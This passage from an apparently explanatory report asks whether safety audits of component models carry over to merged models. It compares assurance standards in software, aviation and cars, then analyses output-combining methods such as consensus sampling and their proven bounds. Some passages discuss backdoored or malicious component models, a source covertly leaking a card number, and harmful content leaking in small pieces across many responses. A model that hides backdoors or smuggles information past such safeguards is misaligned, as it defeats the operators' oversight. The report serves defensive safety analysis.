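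SLSA also states that it doesn't assess code quality or protect users from a producer who intends harm. A product's level is independent of its dependencies' levels, so a merged model could have a level 3 record even if none of its components had any record. SLSA separates the levels because requiring every dependency to reach a level first would force developers to start at the far end of the supply chain, which it describes as the least risky place, and make everyone further along wait.

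### Validated cryptographic modules

The US government standard FIPS 140-3 comes closer to an audit of behaviour. It sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data or check signatures. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the validation programme checks the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The certificate covers a particular version of the module and, where relevant, a particular operating environment.

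According to NIST, which runs the programme, a manufacturer may put a validated module into another product and advertise it as "FIPS 140-3 Inside", as long as the product doesn't alter the module. The manufacturer may not describe the whole product as validated. The certificate also doesn't assure that the product uses the module correctly. For example, a messaging app could contain a validated encryption module and still store the keys where anyone can read them.

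A module that contains another validated module can receive its own certificate, which names the embedded module and applies only when that embedded module is running in its approved mode. NIST uses a similar condition when one module relies on services from a separate one.

Averaged models break the rule against alteration, because averaging changes nearly every weight. Adapter stacks are harder to judge, because the base model's file can keep the same hash while the adapters change what the model computes. If the rule applies to files, the base model counts as unaltered. For a safety audit, however, the rule should apply to the weights in use, which have changed, because an audit of the base model measured its behaviour without the adapters.

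### Composed products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, includes specific requirements for products made from parts that have already passed an evaluation. One part, such as a database, depends on services from another, such as an operating system. The evaluator reuses both earlier evaluations and then has five further tasks:

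- identify everything that the dependent part needs from the base part
- examine the base part's interfaces that provide those services
- confirm that the earlier evaluation of the base part was thorough enough for this use
- test the two parts together
- look for weaknesses that arise from the combination

The third task covers a gap that two correct evaluations can leave. For example, the operating system's evaluators may have treated its clock as irrelevant to security and hardly tested it. If the database uses that clock to decide when passwords expire, the database's security depends on a part that nobody has properly examined.

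Under this method, even the most demanding of the three standard packages for composed products gives assurance only against attackers of fairly modest ability, because the evaluator sees less of the design than in a full evaluation. A manufacturer who wants assurance against stronger attackers needs an ordinary evaluation of the whole product. Smart cards have a separate procedure for this purpose. The laboratory that evaluated the chip gives a detailed technical report to a second laboratory, which uses it to attack the chip and its application together.

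The chip report is a useful template for component audits. Someone merging two models would learn more from a list of the prompts that nearly made each one fail than from two "pass" certificates, and could test the merged model on those prompts.

### Basic checks on public adapters

Public adapters usually come with much less information than a certified chip. *Audit Before You Merge*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows how much damage a simple mix-up can do. It proposes two checks for anyone who wants to merge adapters from a public library:

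- **Base model:** the base named in the adapter's configuration file must be exactly the model that the user intends to modify.
- **Size of the update:** the update's norm must be greater than 1, to exclude adapters that do almost nothing.

The checks rejected two adapters whose public pages listed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. One, supposedly for coding, had a norm of 0.02 and had no measurable effect. The other came from Llama-3, an earlier model with the same architecture, and had a norm of about 46. Its file listed the correct base, so comparing the two names was enough to catch the error.

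To measure the effect of each faulty adapter, the researchers added it to a merge of four adapters that had passed. The original merge scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score was 61.2% with the near-empty adapter added and 38.1% with the adapter for the wrong base model added.

The 21.7-point drop mentioned earlier came from a set in which two faulty adapters replaced two good ones. Retested under the same conditions, the four good adapters lost 9.2 points. The faulty adapters therefore made merging look about 12 points more damaging, or roughly 10 in the paper's summary, and nearly all of the difference came from the one adapter for the wrong base model. Another library might contain worse faults or none, so the figure is stronger evidence that the checks matter than of how much they usually help.

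Screening these adapters also mattered more than choosing a better merging method. Replacing plain addition with a method that removes overlapping directions raised the score of the four good adapters by only 2 points.

Records of origin can catch faults that a short behavioural test misses. The researchers ran ten short prompts with and without each adapter and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. The adapter for the wrong base, which was the main fault, scored 0.10, well within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the good adapters. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are similar enough that the mismatched adapter still produced fluent text, and the damage appeared only on longer problems.

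Such mix-ups appear easy to make. The researchers searched the library for adapters for two popular models and checked a random sample of 80 results. Only six passed. Of the 62 they could load, 41 named a different base and 11 had almost no effect. An adapter that names a different base may still work perfectly well on that base, so the result shows how often a user who relies on search results would pick the wrong file, not how many public adapters are defective.

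The minimum norm of 1 is also less well supported than the paper suggests. According to the paper, any limit from 0.1 to 1.5 would have given the same decisions, but one of the four good adapters had a norm of 1.07 and would have failed at 1.5. That adapter had a real effect, lowering the GSM8K score by about 5 points on its own. A low limit that excludes only near-empty files would be easier to defend.

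The paper acknowledges that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor or weaken refusals. The checks also rely on the developer to name the base honestly, and they assess each adapter separately, so they can't detect pairs like Ding's that are harmful only together. They are worth doing before a merge because they take almost no effort and make later test results easier to interpret.

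### A car part designed for no particular car

Engineers in safety-critical industries ask for much more evidence about how a part behaves. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", which is a part that a supplier develops before knowing which car will use it.

Suppose that a supplier writes software to detect faults in an electric motor that could make a car accelerate unexpectedly. The procedure works as follows:

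1. The supplier assumes a use for the software and a safety requirement. Here, the car must cut the motor's power within 200 milliseconds of a fault.
2. The supplier makes assumptions about the rest of the car, for example that the power switch will respond within 100 milliseconds of receiving a warning.
3. The supplier develops and tests the software to the standard that the assumed danger requires. The tests show that it always detects a fault within 50 milliseconds, so the total is at most 150.
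4. The carmaker receives the software with its test evidence and a written list of the assumptions, and compares each assumption with the actual car.
5. If one is wrong, the carmaker can change the car, ask the supplier to change the software, or show that the difference is harmless. Any change requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid.
6. The carmaker tests the software together with the car's other software, then on the actual hardware, and finally checks in the vehicle that the safety requirement holds.

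If the car's power switch takes 180 milliseconds, the total rises to 230 and the car fails the requirement. The supplier's tests are still correct, and the carmaker doesn't have to repeat them. But the carmaker can use the written assumption to locate the problem before anyone builds a prototype.

ISO 26262 has a different route for existing software that was not developed under the standard. The user can qualify the software by showing that it meets a specification, including under abnormal conditions, but the qualification applies only to an unchanged version.

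The contracts in the previous section required a proved limit on how much neighbouring adapters could disturb each other. A carmaker can approve a part without such a proof because tests of the complete car provide part of the evidence. An adapter developer could do the same now by stating which base model, range of adapter strengths and kinds of neighbouring adapters the audit assumed. Whoever builds the stack would check these assumptions to help find problems early, but would still need to test the finished stack.

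### Reusable software in aircraft

In 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out a comparable route in AC 20-148, an advisory circular on reusable software components. The circular covers software such as operating systems and communication libraries, which a supplier may want to sell for many aircraft. The FAA normally approves software only as part of a particular aircraft, engine or item of equipment, so without this route every applicant would have to present all the evidence again.

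The circular builds on DO-178, a standard that lists objectives for developing and checking aviation software. For each objective, the supplier states whether the reusable component earns full credit, partial credit or none. Tests of an operating system's basic functions might earn full credit. The operating system's response time depends on the computer and the other programs running on it, so the company that installs the system has to measure response time on the real equipment.

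The FAA first examines the component as part of a certification project. If the evidence is sufficient, it gives the supplier an acceptance letter that later applicants can use, although the letter doesn't approve their systems or aircraft. The supplier must also give these applicants a data sheet that lists the component's limitations, its interfaces, any known faults that could matter and the work that remains for the integrator. Before relying on the letter, an applicant must confirm that the component is the same version, that its assumptions hold and that any unused functions can't cause harm. The applicant then completes the outstanding objectives and tests the component in the new system.

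Integrated modular avionics, in which many programs share an aircraft's computers, follows a similar sequence. The guidance document DO-297 describes separate acceptance stages for a hardware or software module, an application, the complete set of shared computers, and their installation in the aircraft. Evidence from each stage counts towards the next. DO-297 also treats changing a module and reusing it elsewhere as separate tasks, each with its own evidence.

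Partial credit would suit model audits better than a single verdict. An audit of a component model could earn full credit for establishing where the training data came from, partial credit for its choice of test prompts, and none for its measured refusal rate. Whoever merges the model would then know what work remained.

### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported in July.

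The board traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably. The board reconstructed the following sequence:

1. A routine for aligning the unit before lift-off continued to run for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this had allowed a countdown to restart quickly after a late interruption. On Ariane 5, it had no purpose.
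2. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
3. The software had no protection against this error, so the backup unit shut down. The main unit failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later.
4. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer interpreted as real measurements. It swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

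The engineers left out the protection deliberately. They had found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, to limit the load on the computer. They had concluded that the other three either couldn't physically grow too large or had a wide safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4. But the board found that this reasoning was hard to locate in the documentation, and the requirements for the reused unit did not include Ariane 5's flight path.

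Testing the unit with simulated data from an Ariane 5 flight could have revealed the problem, but nobody had done this. In tests of the complete flight system, engineers had replaced the real units with a computer simulation of them, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual flight data, it failed in the same way.

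The inertial reference unit's record on Ariane 4 was sound evidence about how it performed on that rocket. The mistake was to treat that record as a reason not to test the unit under Ariane 5's conditions. Skipping safety tests on a merged model because its components passed is a similar mistake, and harder to justify. The Ariane unit ran almost the same software on both rockets and failed because its inputs were different. Merging changes a component's weights and can also change its inputs at every layer after the first.

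The backup failed because it ran the same software on the same data. Keeping a second copy of a merged model would likewise not protect against a fault introduced by merging.

### What carries over to merged models

Practice in these industries supports crediting component audits for what they established under the conditions tested, while still requiring whoever combines the parts to assess the result. For a merged model, the assessor can reasonably reuse the audits' identity checks, searches for obvious defects, test prompts and lists of known weaknesses, but needs new measurements of the merged model's safety.

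A reused part normally still exists inside the product, so engineers can find, isolate and replace it. The comparison fails for models merged by averaging, because no part of the merged model corresponds to a single component. An adapter stack is an intermediate case, provided that the adapters stay in separate files.

| Task | Ordinary part | Adapter in a stack | Component of an averaged model |
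|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the product contains the audited version | Compare hashes or part numbers | Compare hashes | Recompute the merge from the recorded components |
| Turn it off | Often possible | Possible | Requires a new merge without it |
| Replace it after finding a flaw | Replace it and retest the affected functions | Replace it and retest every stack that used it | Make a new merge and retest all of it |
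| Keep its faults away from other parts | Possible with good partitioning | No reliable method | No reliable method |

Reuse saves less work with merged models than in a car or aircraft, for the reasons given in the last two rows. An engineer who replaces a braking sensor can often show that the change doesn't affect the radio, and so doesn't need to retest the radio. Changing one component of a merged model could affect any answer, so nobody can say in advance which tests are still valid.

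Metallurgy may be a closer comparison than cars or aircraft. A foundry checks the purity of its copper and tin before making bronze, because a bad ingot can ruin the batch. It also tests the strength of the bronze, which isn't determined by the strengths of the copper and tin.

Some researchers want software to calculate the credit automatically. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for each safety claim about a model or dataset. The record contains the property, a description, the measurement method, the result, the evidence and the conditions, and a hash ties it to the exact file. Rules then derive claims about a combined system from claims about its parts. In Zhao's example of a conservative rule, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and the pair gets the lower score.

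The records are a good idea, but this rule isn't conservative. Suppose three models vote on ten images and each is right about six. All three are right about the same four images, and on each of the other six only one model is right. The majority vote is then right about four, fewer than any single model. The rule would also have failed for the blends of Qwen-2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version, which scored below both parents on ToxiGen. A system that used the rule to approve merges would give untested models precise but unjustified scores.

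### Standards for AI in cars and aircraft

Both industries have begun to write rules for machine learning. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that extends the approach of ISO 26262. It covers requirements, training data, testing, the overall safety argument and monitoring after release. It doesn't appear to contain a procedure for a model made by averaging other models or stacking adapters. A carmaker would presumably have to treat such a model as a new AI component and provide evidence for the finished weights.

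The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, also from 2024. An applicant who wants to reuse a trained model must assess whether its intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new application. For off-the-shelf models, the applicant must also analyse any functions that the new system doesn't need and prepare to deactivate them. Ariane 5's alignment routine was one such function.

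This guidance also doesn't appear to mention merging, and its last requirement would be hard for a merged model to meet. Engineers could have switched off the alignment routine after lift-off without affecting the rest of the unit, and the inquiry board recommended doing so. An averaged model has no separate block of weights that a developer could switch off to remove an unwanted ability inherited from one component. The developer could train the model to suppress that ability or filter the model's outputs, but would then have to test how well this worked on the merged model.

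## Can models be combined in a way that preserves guarantees?

Guarantees can survive if a system combines the outputs of separate models instead of their weights, because each component stays as the auditors tested it. The method of combining the outputs determines how much of the audit evidence applies to the whole system.

### Choosing one model for each response

The simplest method picks one audited model at random for each prompt and lets it write the whole response. If the system picks model 1 with probability w, and the two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the system's failure rate is exactly

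$$w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

When a system picks one of two models at random for each prompt, with equal probability, and the models fail 0.1% and 0.3% of the time, the system fails 0.2% of the time. Its failure rate is the average of theirs, so if both models stay within a limit on the same prompts, the system does too. Audit verdicts on the two models therefore carry over to the system, but they may not carry over to a model made by averaging their weights, which can behave in ways neither component does.

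The method doesn't reduce the danger from a bad component. If one of three models has a backdoor and always fails on a particular prompt, the system fails on that prompt a third of the time.

### Mixing token by token

A system can also average the models' probabilities for each token, so that every model influences every word. This loses the guarantee. Suppose that model 1 always begins with "a" and never follows it with "b". Model 2 never begins with "a", but would always write "b" after an "a". Neither model ever produces "ab". An equal mixture produces it with probability

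$$\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0\right)\times\left(\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1\right)=\tfrac14$$

Testing model 2's own responses would not reveal the problem, because model 2 never writes the "a" that triggers it. Something similar could happen with refusals. One model might open with "Sure" and then offer a harmless alternative. The other might refuse from the first word, but carry out the request if the answer already began with "Sure".

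*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports significant differences between scoring text token by token and scoring whole strings. Its method for combining models therefore favours partial texts that look likely to become good whole responses.

### The overlap rule

A stricter method keeps only what both models are likely to say. For a given prompt, let q₁(y) and q₂(y) be the probabilities that the two models give to a complete response y. The combined system takes the smaller probability for each response and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

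$$p(y)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \min\{q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\}$$

Z is the overlap between the models. It is 1 if they behave identically and 0 if they have no responses in common. Since the minimum is never larger than either probability, the chance of a response in any harmful set U satisfies

$$p(U)\le\frac{\min\{q_1(U),\,q_2(U)\}}{Z}$$

In the example below, model 1 gives the harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the system gives it about 0.17% of the time when the overlap is 0.6.

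| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safe answer | 70.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Second safe answer | 29.9 | 69.7 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| Harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 |

In the "ab" example, one model always begins with "a" and the other never does, so the overlap is zero and the system can't produce an answer.

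The rule comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which defines a model as k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, its output stays within k bits of the output of a model trained without that work. Under the paper's stricter measure, no response is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the model trained without the work. Vyas et al. achieve this by splitting the training data so that each work appears in only one half, training a model on each half and taking the pointwise minimum of the two models' probabilities. For any given work, at least one of the two models was trained without it. If the two models have an overlap of 0.6, k is at most 0.74 bits.

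A combined model can be safer than either of its components. In one example, each of two models reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Choosing between the models at random would still reproduce one of the works half the time. Combining them by taking the pointwise minimum of their probabilities never reproduces either work, because each model gives zero probability to the other's memorised work.

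Rescaling can also be dangerous when the overlap is tiny. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that, with a specially constructed training method, the rule can reproduce a copyrighted work with certainty when the prompt contains only the work's unprotected ideas. Suppose that one model always answers this prompt with the work, and the other does so one time in a billion. The work is then the only response they share, so rescaling raises its probability from one in a billion to 1. The formula still holds, but it gives a limit of 100%. An auditor who measures overlap only on ordinary prompts would miss this.

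Overlap also tends to shrink as responses get longer. Vyas and colleagues applied the minimum token by token to two language models with 350 million weights each, and k averaged 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, k would total 22.8 bits for a 100-token response, which multiplies the limit by about 7 million. This may be acceptable for copyright, because a model that has never seen a particular 100-token passage is extremely unlikely to write it. But if a model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the limit would be useless because it would exceed 100%.

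### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the danger of rescaling by allowing the system to abstain. Their algorithm uses k models, of which the operator assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. It makes up to R attempts:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that response.
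3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the response is rejected, try again, and abstain after R rejections.

With three models and s = 2, the algorithm always accepts a response if all three models give it the same probability. If one model gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.0001 each, the algorithm accepts it about one time in 3,000.

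By the theorem, for any set of unsafe responses, the system's failure rate is at most R times the average failure rate of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of drawing a given response is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe responses and up to R rounds gives the bound. For example, if two of three models are audited and each fails 0.01% of the time, and R is 4, the system fails at most 0.04% of the time, even if the third model always tries to cause harm.

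The abstention rate depends on overlap, but the limit on failures doesn't. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, the theory guarantees only that the system abstains at most 0.9ᴿ of the time. Raising R from 4 to 20 lowers this bound from 66% to 12% but raises the failure limit from 0.04% to 0.2%.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an image containing the number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, however, the true leak rate could be as high as 12%. The other two sources were the same image model sampled twice, so they overlapped perfectly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained language models may overlap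 very little, and they expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

The assumption that s models are safe also has to hold for the prompt in question. This is plausible for backdoors, since an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models, but less plausible for jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once. Components fine-tuned from the same base model may also share its weaknesses, so their clean audits can't be treated as independent safeguards.

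*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and instead returns one of the rejected responses after R rejections. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in its experiments, but its limit on failures has an extra term for prompts that reach this step. If each round has a 10% chance of success and R is 3, 73% of prompts reach it. The paper treats the term as negligible, which is justified only when R is large enough to make abstention rare anyway. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that abstains less often than theirs must have a weaker worst-case guarantee.

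### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, address a narrower problem, which is keeping a specialised chatbot on topic. Their system, VALID, pairs a capable model L with a small guide model G trained only on text from the permitted domain. L proposes a response y to the prompt x, and the system accepts it if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$$

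where N is the length of the response in tokens and k is a chosen threshold. After T rejected proposals, the system abstains. For every prompt, the chance that the system gives a particular response is then at most

$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

This holds because a response from L is accepted only if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G's, and L has at most T attempts. The guide, G, never sees the prompt, so no jailbreak can change the limit. For example, if G gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, then G(y) is 2⁻²⁰⁰. With k = 5 and one attempt, no prompt can raise that response's probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

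The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, not the total probability of going off topic. A dangerous answer might have billions of possible wordings, so even a limit of one in 10 billion on each could allow a substantial total risk. Emde and colleagues consider the total impractical to calculate, so they report the largest limit for any response in a finite test set of unwanted responses.

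In a test on medical questions, the system used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide model with 184 million weights. Without restriction, the main model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each unwanted test response, the score fell to 66.7%, and the system rejected 15% of acceptable medical responses. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced the score to 47.7%.

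A response can also be on topic but unsafe. The guide captures little of a sentence's meaning and may not distinguish a correct dose from a fatal one in a similar sentence. It is also applied to each response without the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a normal answer even if the user asked how often to shower.

### A budget for token-by-token mixing

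Mixing models' predictions token by token can preserve a guarantee if the system limits how far the whole response departs from a trusted model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a "risky" model with a "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, the system moves as close as it can to the risky model's probabilities without exceeding a budget for divergence from the safe model. These divergences add up over the response, like the privacy losses described earlier, so the budgets for individual tokens limit the total. The system can save unused budget for later tokens.

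Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the excess copying. Generating text with a safe model of 1.8 billion weights and a risky one of 70 billion took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

The main guarantee uses KL divergence, which averages over responses, so it is weaker than a limit on each response. If the safe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, a one-bit budget for the whole response could let that rate rise to about 16.5%. Under the stricter measure behind the overlap rule, one bit could at most double the rate to 0.2%. He and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee for the stricter measure.

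### Putting a merged model inside

Several of these guarantees still hold if the operator replaces one of the models with a merge that nobody has audited.

| Method | Does the guarantee survive the replacement? | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one model at random | No, because the merge's own failure rate enters the average | Direct tests of the merge |
| Overlap rule with one audited model | Yes, with the audited model's failure rate | The overlap on each relevant prompt |
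| Consensus sampling | Yes, if s safe models remain besides the merge | Audits of those s models |
| Domain certification | Yes, if the merge replaces L and the guide stays the same | A new measurement of rejections |
| Anchored decoding | Yes, if the merge replaces the risky model | An audit of the safe model |

The guarantees that survive depend on an unmerged model that still runs alongside the merged one. The bound on failures doesn't include the merged model's weights, so the merge's interaction term can't invalidate it. For example, consensus sampling over the merged model and one audited component, with s = 1, limits the system's failure rate to R times the component's.

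Domain certification is the most convenient case for someone who changes merge recipes often, because the limit depends only on the guide, the threshold, the number of attempts and the length of the response. Many recipes could therefore share one certificate, although their rejection rates might differ.

### What the guarantees cost

Keeping models separate takes more memory and computation than merging them. At two bytes per weight, three models with 7 billion weights each need about 42 gigabytes, while a merged model needs about 14. Adapters can share one copy of the base model, but the system still has to run that model separately with each adapter. Consensus sampling also requires generating a response in every round and calculating its probability under all the models.

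Combining models to preserve guarantees need not reduce ordinary quality much. In the experiment by Vyas and colleagues, the token-by-token minimum predicted text slightly better than either model alone, with a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.20. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* found that methods that favor agreement between models improved accuracy more reliably than averaging their probabilities, because the component models limit how well averaging performs.

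The more serious loss is of skills that only the merged model has. Suppose a merge of a German model and a mathematics model correctly solves a problem in German half the time, while each component does so once in a million attempts. If the operator runs consensus sampling on all three with s = 2 and R = 4, the system will give a correct solution at most four times in a million. The theorem's bound applies to any set of responses, so it limits new abilities as much as new dangers. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a model that stands out as a "genius" could also be the malicious one.

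Domain certification and anchored decoding can preserve more of the merged model's abilities because a response only has to be plausible under the guide, which needn't be able to produce it reliably. A larger divergence budget also gives the merged model more freedom, but weakens the guarantee.

### Long interactions

All these guarantees cover single responses. If a system fails on 0.17% of prompts and the failures are independent, a user who sends 1,000 prompts has about an 81% chance of seeing at least one failure.

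Information can also leak in pieces too small for the guarantee to block. Cohen proves that, for any positive k, a model can be k-near access-free and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set over many queries with probability above 99%. Consensus sampling has a similar weakness. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, which is 2 bits for R = 3. The hidden card number in their experiment was 67 bits long, so the limit would allow the unsafe source to leak it over 34 responses.

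Earlier responses also become part of later prompts. If a system picks a new model for each turn, model 1 can write "a" in one turn and model 2 can add "b" in the next, so the token-mixing problem recurs across turns. If the system picks one model at random for the whole conversation, its failure rate is again the exact average of the models' rates, provided that auditors measured those rates on whole conversations.

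## What do AI rules and audit schemes accept for a model built from assessed parts?

AI laws usually place duties on whoever trains a model or changes it substantially. Someone who averages two published models may not legally count as doing either, even if the result behaves very differently from both. The EU has detailed guidance on modified models, while the newest US state laws on AI audits mainly regulate large developers and auditors. None of these rules appears to treat a merged model as having passed an audit because its parts did.

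### Who is the provider of a merged model in the EU?

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into other companies' products. The provider of such a model must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have further safety duties. The Act's *Recital 97* notes that people may modify or fine-tune these models "into new models", so the law needs a way to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

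Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

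The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any changes the original provider makes to a model after its main training run are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Cohere's merges of its own expert models would presumably count as stages in developing one model. An outside firm that made the same merge from published files would have to apply the threshold.

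A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and any new training data. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

### Why a merge falls below the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²³. Averaging the model with another of the same size takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 21 billion operations, which is 10 trillion times below the threshold.

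The result could change if a regulator also counted the work behind the merge. The table gives four possibilities for this model.

| Work counted | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two models | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | One ten-trillionth |
| Running 1,000 recipes on 3,000 prompts, at 500 tokens each | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuning three components on 100 million tokens each | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.006% |
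| Training one component on a further 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 120% |

Only the last case crosses the threshold, and only if the component's earlier training counts as part of the modification. Most merges of published fine-tuned models would stay far below it under any of these methods.

The available accounts of the test differ on whether a developer who stays below the compute threshold can still become a provider. CMS treats compute as an indicator and significant change as the actual test. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes a case-by-case assessment, in which a significant change is generally presumed above one third of the original compute. On this reading, a merged model that has lost most of its refusals or gained hazardous knowledge could make its developer a provider,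 however little compute the merge took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

The broader reading makes more sense for merges, because compute is a very poor measure of how much a merge changes behaviour. The FAQ's reading is easier to apply, and a developer who relied on it could cite an official text. But under that reading, nobody would have a provider's duties for the merged model itself, although the providers of the original models would keep their duties for those models.

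Counting compute also requires a single original model. R1T Chimera combines parts of R1 and V3-0324, so it could count as a modification of either. The one-third rule gives no obvious way to choose between parent models that took different amounts of compute to train.

### Relying on the assessment of a similar model

The EU rules come closest to verdict transfer in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, this chapter applies only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk, so it won't affect most people who merge models.

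The chapter normally requires independent outside evaluators. According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that providers of "similarly safe or safer" models don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports.

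Suppose a provider merges an assessed model with a fine-tuned version of it and wants to use this exemption. The assessed model is the natural reference, but the provider still has to benchmark the merged model and show that the two are similar. This is a lighter form of direct testing, in which the old assessment only supplies the standard for comparison.

The outcome could depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Gemma merges described earlier show this, though they are far too small for the systemic-risk category. At a coefficient of 0.5, the merge was within 2.4 points of the instruction-tuned model on hazardous knowledge, which an assessor might call comparable, but it scored only half as well on ToxiGen. A provider who reported only the hazardous-knowledge score could claim a similarity that the ToxiGen result contradicts.

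A merge also has several parents, and it may resemble different parents on different risks. For each risk, a careful provider would compare the merge with the safest assessed parent, and wouldn't use the exemption for that risk if the merge did worse.

### Classifying modified models by their behaviour

A test based on behaviour would avoid the problem with compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Their report is one of six external studies meant to inform how the Act works in practice (Joint Research Centre, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025). The proposal has no legal force and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

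Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer a measure based on capability profiles, which give a model's level in each of four cognitive domains. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If the original model's levels are (5, 4, 6, 3) and the modified model's are (5.5, 3.5, 6, 3), the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a chosen limit. The researchers don't suggest a limit because they consider that a policy decision.

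They chose this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would be useful for merges of merges. If the limit is 1 and three successive merges each raise the same level by 0.4, all three would pass if the developer compared each one only with its predecessor. The third is 1.2 away from the original model, so it would fail a comparison with the original.

Their alternative compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA, is

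$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

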